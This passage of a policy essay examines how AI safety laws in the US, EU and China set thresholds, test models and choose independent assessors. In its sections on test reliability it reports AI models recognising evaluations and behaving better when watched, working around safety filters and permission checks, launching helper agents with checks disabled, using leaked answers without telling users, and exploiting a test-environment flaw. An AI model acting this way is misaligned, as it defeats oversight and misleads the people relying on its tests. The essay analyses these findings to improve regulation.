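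The law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. One flattering remark in a million conversations presumably doesn't show that a company's measures were unreasonable, but one in every ten conversations might. The company has to guess at what rate between these a court would find its measures unreasonable.

Defining the harm is also difficult. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) called it one of the most important and difficult tasks in a parallel bill, and worried that a duty to assess risks might imply a guarantee against all harm. The bill's June 2026 provision on flattery, for example, defined sycophancy as validating a user's desires mainly to increase engagement, to an extent likely to impair the user's judgement. A tester would have struggled to establish that from a transcript. The final wording refers to excessive praise, which is much easier to recognise. But a chatbot can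 endorse a terrible plan without praising anyone, and the Stanford study measured endorsement, so the wording may miss some of the behaviour that worried legislators.

The law protects adults much less. A separate provision requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, but the new assessments and audits concern children. A company can avoid most of the duties by banning children and checking ages as the law requires. The law doesn't cover a model that businesses use only to write software, even if that model could shut down a power grid.

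One statute could cover both kinds of harm. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill proposed in Illinois, would have applied catastrophic-risk duties to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its child-safety duties would have applied regardless of training compute, to companies with at least $25 million in revenue whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. Both groups would have had to publish a safety plan and the results of their assessments. The frontier law that Illinois enacted covers only catastrophic risks.

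### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

California and Illinois let each large developer choose its own danger thresholds. In Illinois, the developer must describe in its safety framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe the safeguards it applies based on those assessments, and it must comply with the framework.

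For example, a framework might require stronger security once a model doubles the share of novices who can complete a certain laboratory procedure. If a new model triples that share and the developer releases it with the old security, the developer has broken the law. The same release would be lawful if the framework had set the threshold at a tenfold increase.

The developer can also change the threshold. Illinois requires it to publish a materially modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. A company could therefore raise the threshold after finding that its new model exceeds it. Journalists and competitors would probably notice the published change. This might deter a company that cares about its reputation, though less so if several competitors had already loosened their own thresholds.

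This approach lets companies adjust their tests as they learn, but it sets no minimum standard. Didech's bill would have added one by forbidding large developers to use or deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. Courts are used to deciding what is unreasonable, and the provision would have given them a reason to examine whether a company's thresholds were sensible as well as whether the company had followed them.

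The EU's code gives developers somewhat less freedom. Signatories define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. Signatories must also explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They still set the acceptable level themselves, but the European Commission can challenge it.

### A general test of benefit and risk

The FRONTIER Act would hold the largest developers to a single standard. Their safeguards would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

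The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. Most people would consider a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster far too high. The definition permits this result, although the bill doesn't require this calculation and an assessor could give extra weight to disasters.

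A model can also pass the test when its developer could cheaply reduce the risk further. Suppose $100 million of extra security would cut the chance of catastrophe in the example from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall by $9 billion, but the developer wouldn't have to spend the money because the model has already passed. A test of reasonable care would probably require the spending. Adding a duty to take precautions whose benefits clearly exceed their cost would fix this defect.

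The risks and benefits being compared are also both very uncertain. Nobody has good data on how often a model of a given capability causes a catastrophe, and a company selling a model can easily find an optimistic forecast of its benefits. Those benefits may go largely to the company's customers and shareholders, while an attack may harm people who are neither.

Under the bill, independent verification organizations would apply the test. Each applicant for a license would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments and could revoke a license if new technology made an organization's methods obsolete. Methods could therefore change without new legislation. But two licensed organizations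 could reach different conclusions about the same model, and the definition provides no way to decide which is right.

### China's numerical pass marks

China has gone furthest in setting numerical pass marks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, sets out an assessment that companies should complete and submit when they file a service with the regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Its text, in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the main figures from the 2024 document. Tech Jack Solutions points out that the "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, but the standard expressly supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

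Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, violence or obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services that need particular care, such as medical information and psychological counselling.

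The assessment begins with the training data. The company samples each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups of risks. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters the remaining data with keyword lists, automated classifiers and human checks. Under the 2024 document, people must also review at least 4,000 items from the whole collection and find at least 96% acceptable.

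Next, the company writes its test questions. The 2024 document requires at least 2,000, and Tech Jack Solutions reports the same minimum for the 2025 standard. There must be at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The company has to update the questions at least once a month.

The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and checks the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The 2024 document requires the company to check by human review, keywords and classifier, and the model must reach 90% in each check. The national standard keeps the 90% minimum.

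A model could pass by refusing every question, so the company tests refusals separately. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It then samples 300 from each set.

| Test in the 2024 document | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, human review | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
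| Training data, keywords and classifiers | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can meet the overall pass mark despite serious weaknesses. The minimum numbers of questions for each risk add up to 1,130, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. If only 20 questions concern inaccurate answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point and could still pass easily, since the rules allow 100 bad answers.

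The numerical tests cover almost no catastrophic risks. The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing that instruction.

### For and against fixed pass marks

With a pass mark, a company knows what it has to achieve before it spends money on a launch. The regulator gets results that look comparable across companies, and a company can't decide after a bad test that its result was acceptable. Small companies may benefit most. A firm with ten employees can test a model with 1,000 questions, but it would struggle to write and defend its own theory of acceptable risk.

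China's refusal tests also show how regulators can use numerical limits to discourage needless refusals. A vague duty to prevent harm encourages companies to make their chatbots refuse anything sensitive. A chatbot that did so would fail China's tests, which set a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and a maximum for harmless ones. Copying China's political categories into an American statute would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, but a statute could set a minimum refusal rate for requests for self-harm instructions and a maximum for ordinary questions about depression.

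The usual objection is that companies will train their models to pass the test. In China, the company writes the questions, and the national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but if the company uses the same questions for training and the final assessment, the score is weak evidence of how the model will handle questions it hasn't seen. A model might learn to refuse a particular request for a bomb recipe but still answer it when a user phrases it as a scene in a novel.

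Some of this is avoidable. A regulator or outside tester could keep a secret set of questions, replace it regularly and make sure no developer trains on it. The law could also set a pass mark for each kind of harm, so that good results on discrimination would not compensate for bad ones on medicine. These changes would not help if a model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual, nor would they remove the statistical error that comes from small samples.

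Choosing the pass mark is harder, and neither Chinese document explains why 90% is safe enough. The test questions are deliberately risky, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that 10% of ordinary conversations go wrong. Converting one rate into the other requires data on how people use the service. A regulator could set the first pass mark near what the best current models achieve and raise it as they improve, which would at least force the worst products to catch up.

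Fixed pass marks seem to suit everyday harms best, where failures are common enough to count and experts largely agree on a good answer. They work less well for catastrophes, because a single failure may be intolerable and testers may not think of the most dangerous request. For those risks, a law could require developers to set measurable thresholds, let a regulator reject any that are too weak, and forbid developers to relax them without approval.

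### Who writes the technical standards

A law that leaves the details to technical standards depends on which standards exist. By 2026 there were many standards for managing AI, fewer for testing language models, and hardly any for deciding what test result is safe enough.

In the United States, the main source of guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organization can identify, measure and manage risks. A 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI and lists 12 risks, including invented facts, harmful bias and weapons information. Both documents are voluntary. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models and drafts guidance. In January 2026 the center published draft practices for choosing automated benchmark tests of language models,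 running them and reporting the results. An assessor could use this draft to judge whether a test was done competently, but it sets no passing score.

The international bodies ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee has published more than 20, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies a management system, which covers who is responsible for AI in an organization, how the organization assesses risks and how it corrects problems. A company can be certified under this standard without anyone testing its model's responses.

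CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the requirement it covers. This work has run well behind schedule, and it concerns high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Until there are standards for general-purpose models, companies that provide them can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

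A separate Chinese standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), sets out metrics and methods for testing large models' capabilities in understanding and generation. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies are useful drafters because they know where models fail, but they also have an interest in a pass mark that their own products can reach.

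American industry groups prefer the international process to standards written by a single state. The Business Software Alliance argued in August 2026 that California's SB 813 could lead the state away from international standards and favour particular methods before the field had matured. An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have expertise in every field from medicine to transport, while established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. Legislators removed the commission from the bill on August 24.

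The Chamber was right about expertise, but "many years" is a serious drawback when developers replace their best models every few months. A small public institute could publish test methods for language models every six months, in consultation with the larger bodies. Without something like this, a developer in Illinois, which must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, could meet that duty by citing documents that are mostly about management.

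## Getting test results that can be relied on

If a developer reports that its model refused all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test before release, a regulator can't tell from that number alone how safe the model is. The requests may differ from those real users make, or may have appeared in the model's training data. The testers may have been less skilled than a determined user at getting the model to comply. A sample of 3,000 can also miss rare failures by chance. The model may also have detected the test and behaved better than it would outside testing.

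### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test is valid if its score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The American state laws cover, among other things, the risk that a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model can pass a multiple-choice virology exam, which tests related knowledge, and still be unable to help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

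Many published tests have doubtful validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, found by searching 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

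These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement scored 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, which may be better or worse than the specialised tests that developers now run for weapons and hacking. Still, a legislature that told companies to use "recognised benchmarks" would be relying on tests like these.

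A doubtful test is a particular problem when the company decides what the result means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test of how well the model can run online influence campaigns. A variant trained without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but they also let the company set aside a worrying score. A rule could require developers to treat such a result as crossing the threshold until they have a better test.

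Validity also depends on which version of the system the testers used. On Anthropic's claude.ai service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test of the bare model would have understated the product's safety. Overstating safety is more dangerous, and testing only the product can lead to this error because a good result may not hold for a business customer who writes a different system prompt. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a 2026 position paper, found that the same supporting software raised one measure to its maximum for one model but did not change it for another, so testers can't assume that a safeguard that works on one model will work on the next.

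### Leaked answers and broken questions

Contamination means that a model was exposed to a test's questions or answers before being tested, usually through its training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers used as a standard measure of coding ability. In each problem, the model must fix a fault in a real open-source program, and automatic checks show whether the fix works.

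In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct fixes.

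That is about 82 flawed problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score roughly 84%, so the best models were close to the highest score they could earn on merit. Some had probably solved individual problems that they could not have solved on merit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case it used later release notes for the program in its written reasoning. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of a problem.

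OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, and that engineers judged 249 broken in another review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Either benchmark would have been a poor choice to name in a statute.

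A model can also be exposed to leaked answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that answers to a web-search test had spread to public pages, where a model could come across them while searching.

The effect of contamination depends on the test. Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous capability, but safer than it is in a test of refusals. The first error is bad for the developer but fairly safe for the public.

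### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by giving it better instructions, tools or more time to reason. Regulators should be especially suspicious of weak elicitation because, unlike contamination, it makes a model look less capable, which helps a developer that wants to report a low risk.

The number of attempts alone can change a test's conclusion. If a model completes a hacking task on 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. An attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20). The tester's result is accurate for a single attempt, but most attackers would try more than once.

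NAAIMES, a network of government bodies in ten jurisdictions including the United States, the EU and Japan, has published guidance on elicitation for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators record how much reasoning they allowed the model, how many attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on. It also recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for improving the instructions, and the rest for the final score.

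The last set guards against the opposite error, overstating the model's ability. An evaluator makes this error by adjusting the instructions until the model does well on certain questions, then reporting the score on those same questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Testers cannot rule out that a better elicitation method would have revealed more capability. A report can show at most that the model failed a task despite a stated amount of effort by the testers, which a regulator can compare with the effort a serious attacker would make. For severe risks, testers should also test the model with its refusals removed, since an attacker may find a way around them.

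### What a clean result proves

The 3,000 refusals at the start of this section's example can support a precise claim if each request was an independent trial and together they represented real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

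p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, but if people hold a billion conversations a day with the model, the result is still consistent with up to a million failures a day.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in a billion conversations |
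|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

This calculation needs several assumptions, and real tests often break them.

The trials must represent the use the claim is about. If the test contained only dangerous requests, the bound applies only to those. If one in every 10,000 conversations included such a request, there would be 100,000 dangerous requests a day and at most 100 failures. But attackers don't choose their wording at random. Someone who finds a wording that works can repeat and share it, so the failure rate among attackers could be close to 100% even if it is tiny for everyone else.

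The trials must also be independent. If the testers wrote 100 scenarios and worded each one in 30 ways, they would have 3,000 questions, but only 100 independent trials if the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3%, or 30 million failures a day. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations from about 2,100 scenarios, with two AI investigators taking each scenario. If none had shown a particular failure, the upper bound would be 0.07% if the paired investigations were independent and 0.14% if they always gave the same result.

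Grading errors weaken the result further. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. Selective reporting can distort the result even more. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing the test with no failures, but a developer that runs the test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one such result to publish.

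Chance also affects whether a model meets a legal pass mark. Under China's 90% minimum, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would pass a test of 1,000 questions about one time in six. If the rule instead required 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 90%, a model would need to score about 91.5%, and the 89% model would pass less than 1% of the time.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the score describes only the test questions or the larger population of questions they came from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates the two, and its analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the exact questions in a test but not on similar questions in general. A law almost always concerns the general case, which has the wider margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0%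 of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best.

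These scores show how well models can recognise a test when someone asks them to. During an ordinary task, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may recognise the test and behave as usual. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not match any company's actual traffic. But the ability appears to be spreading. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

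Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios involving crimes such as blackmail, according to a passage from its report quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often said it thought it was being tested. The set consisted of many variants of three scenarios, so a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

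Anthropic examined the newer Mythos 5.2 with a tool that reads a model's internal state, and had another model judge the results. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's recognition that it was being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

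One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an obvious test could underestimate the model's rate of misconduct by a factor of about five.

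In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

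Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. But a model may still recognize a test after such a remark is removed. All six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished tests from real use in their internal states, and a model can do that without writing anything about it.

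The size and even the direction of the effect differ between models, so the evidence does not yet support a standard correction, such as assuming that every model is twice as dangerous as its tests suggest. A regulator should ask for a measurement on the model being tested, and evaluators must be free to return no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

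### What a rule can require

The cheapest requirement is a minimum standard for reporting. Most of the problems above are invisible in a bare score but fairly easy to notice in a full account of the test. A rule could refuse to count any result unless the report gives:

- the exact model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards;
- the claim that the test should support, with evidence that it does;
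- the number of questions, runs and attempts, and a margin of error;
- how the testers checked the grading against human judgement;
- any signs of leaked answers or of the model recognising the test;
- every run of the test, including those the testers discarded.

According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice already expects model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. American guidance, such as the draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is voluntary. A later draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organizations build tests around their own objectives. This should improve validity, but tailor-made tests are harder to compare across companies, so a regulator would probably want a few common tests as well.

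A rule can also require hidden test questions. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on data that NIST keeps to itself. Its first tasks are image analysis, but a regulator could use the same arrangement to test refusals or medical advice. However, outsiders can't find broken questions if the questions are secret. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. A sensible compromise is to let a second team inspect the hidden questions in confidence and to publish them once they are no longer in use.

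That second team could also repeat the most important tests. It should write some of its own questions and instructions, because rerunning the first team's code would reproduce the first team's mistakes. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro show the value of this, since they agreed that the benchmark had serious faults but differed by 49 in how many tasks they found faulty. Replication is expensive, and NAAIMES leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A law could require replication only for results that decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold. Who should do this work and how much access they need are separate choices.

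Monitoring after release can catch failures that are too rare for a test of practical size to find reliably. During internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. This behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 3,000 independent trials would miss it about 74% of the time.

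Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened and only if the monitor recognises it, and a developer can't watch copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere. But monitoring lets test results be compared with behaviour in real use, which a laboratory test alone can't do. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each audit finding include its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A test result could expire in the same way if monitoring showed that the model behaved much worse in use than in the test.

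### False assurance and useful failures

An unreliable test can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. A minister may cite a good score to reject stricter rules, and a hospital may rely on it instead of running its own checks. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that developers use to justify a release. On this view, a legislature should wait until tests improve before giving them any legal weight.

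Even crude tests catch common failures. If a model fails on 1% of requests, 3,000 independent trials will almost certainly reveal it. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, despite its limits, found that the model was less honest under pressure than recent models. In coding tasks with a leaked solution, it used the answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, but without tests, a company would have learned of such behaviour from its customers.

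The case for waiting is therefore mainly a reason not to rely too heavily on good results. A law can let regulators act on bad results without treating good ones as proof of safety or a defence against liability. This works well for capabilities, because completing a dangerous task without leaked answers shows that a model is capable of it. Behaviour is harder to judge, since the OpenAI study suggests that some models act worse in tests than in use. A developer whose model fails a test of behaviour should be able to respond with data from real use, provided that the regulator can check the data.

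## Choosing the testers and keeping them independent

A law can require three separate jobs: auditing a company's compliance, testing its model, and judging whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. For example, a company might promise in its safety framework to strengthen security for any model that doubles the share of novices who can complete a certain laboratory procedure. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test it promised and acted on the result. An evaluator would give the model to novices and count how many succeed. Whoever judges the remaining risk might decide that the company set its threshold too high.

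The answers can conflict. The company may pass the audit because it has excellent records of a 60% increase in the novices' success rate. An evaluator who teaches the novices to use the model better may find that the rate triples. The person judging the remaining risk might still accept the model because the procedure is only one of ten steps toward a weapon, or might consider even a 60% increase alarming.

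The jobs also need different people. An accountant who knows no biology could do much of the audit, while the evaluation needs biologists and engineers. Judging the remaining risk takes technical knowledge too, but how much risk the public should accept for a useful product is partly a political question. There is a good case for leaving that decision to an official who answers to voters and uses the evaluator's results as evidence.

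### Which law requires which job

Illinois requires only the yearly audit, which covers everything in the safety frameworks section of the Illinois General Assembly's Act. That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. So if a developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with pathogens, the auditor has some reason to check whether the company's test records support the claim.

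The federal FRONTIER Act, still a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a narrower yearly audit that covers only whether a large developer follows its framework. But it would also make very large developers hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. IVOs would propose their own methods, so an IVO could rely largely on the developer's test results if the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security approved that plan.

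An amendment that Senator Rush offered to a Massachusetts economic development bill in July 2026 has the clearest division of labor. It pairs a yearly compliance audit with an independent evaluation of the developer's models at least every 120 days (Massachusetts Senate, 2026). The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models can automate AI research. They would also review the developer's latest risk report and state whether they disagree with its conclusions. A developer could hire several specialists, as long as together they covered everything.

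A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) would create "third party verifiers", who, despite their name, would only audit. They would check whether a large developer had followed its framework and whether its public statements were consistent with the verifiers' findings. They would also identify parts of the framework that are too vague to check. This is useful because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is so vague that a company can hardly break it.

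Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

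California's SB 813 requires none of the three jobs. Legislators cut a commission from the bill. It would have written separate standards for legal compliance and for more advanced safety, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law only requires a state agency to set criteria for the assessors. The register under its companion, AB 1405, covers only auditors who check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a group that only tests models for dangerous capabilities could probably work in California without registering.

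| Law or proposal | Audit of compliance | Test of the model | Judgement of remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly, for large developers | Depends on the IVO's approved plan | By an IVO, for very large developers, at least every six months |
| Massachusetts amendment | Yearly | At least every 120 days | Evaluator gives an opinion on the developer's conclusions |
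| New York verifier bill | Yearly | Not required | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Not part of the external evaluators' task | By external evaluators, with two exceptions | By the developer; the Commission can challenge it |
| California SB 813 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| California SB 1119 (chatbots for children) | Every two years, from 2029 | Not required | Not required |

### Who picks the assessor

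Illinois, the FRONTIER Act, the Massachusetts amendment and the New York bill all let the developer choose its assessor. The federal bill restricts the choice to licensed IVOs, and New York would restrict it to accredited verifiers from 2029.

This allows a company to shop for a favorable opinion, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five qualified assessors each have an independent 30% chance of calling a borderline set of safeguards adequate. If a regulator assigned one at random, the company would have a 30% chance of passing. If the company could sound out all five before signing a contract, it would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that approved (1 − 0.7^5).

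Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. In Illinois, the developer receives the audit report first and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Under either rule, a developer can still end the contract if it expects an unfavorable report. American securities rules address a similar problem by requiring a listed company that changes its auditor to announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. An AI law could use almost the same wording.

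Assigning assessors would be more effective. A regulator could keep a list of qualified organizations, pick one at random for each developer, and let the developer object for a stated reason, such as the assessor's work for a competitor. Developers would reasonably worry about getting a team that doesn't understand their systems, but even a random choice among three candidates would remove most of the assessor's incentive to please the developer.

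### Who pays

The usual safeguard is to forbid payment that depends on the result. Illinois legislation, the FRONTIER Act, the New York bill, the Massachusetts amendment and SB 813 all contain some version of this ban. It stops only the crudest abuse, because even without such a term in its contract, an assessor knows that a harsh report could lose it next year's work.

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required yearly pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a randomized trial with 473 plants. Plants in the comparison group chose and paid their own auditors, as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technicians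 to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent readings showed that 59% did. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a limit. The plants also cut their pollution, evidently because the audits were more honest. The average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants.

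The trial introduced nearly all the changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment rather than the repeated readings. Smoke is also much easier to measure than catastrophic risk. A regulator could send a second team to repeat an evaluator's test on a model, or to recheck the records an auditor examined. But it couldn't reward an assessor for correctly estimating a 1% chance of disaster, because nobody would know the true figure. The results therefore apply best to audits and model tests, and less well to judgements of acceptable risk.

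The American proposals include parts of this system. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would work like the repeated readings in Gujarat if officials did it often and without warning. The Massachusetts amendment requires the attorney general to provide public money or arrange pooled funding, subject to legislative appropriation. Until another source of funding exists, developers may pay their assessors at reasonable market rates.

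A levy would be more dependable than yearly appropriations. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and a second fee could pay for their assessments. But the regulator would then control the assessors' income, and a government that wants its national companies to win could hire undemanding assessors as easily as a developer could.

### Lessons from Enron

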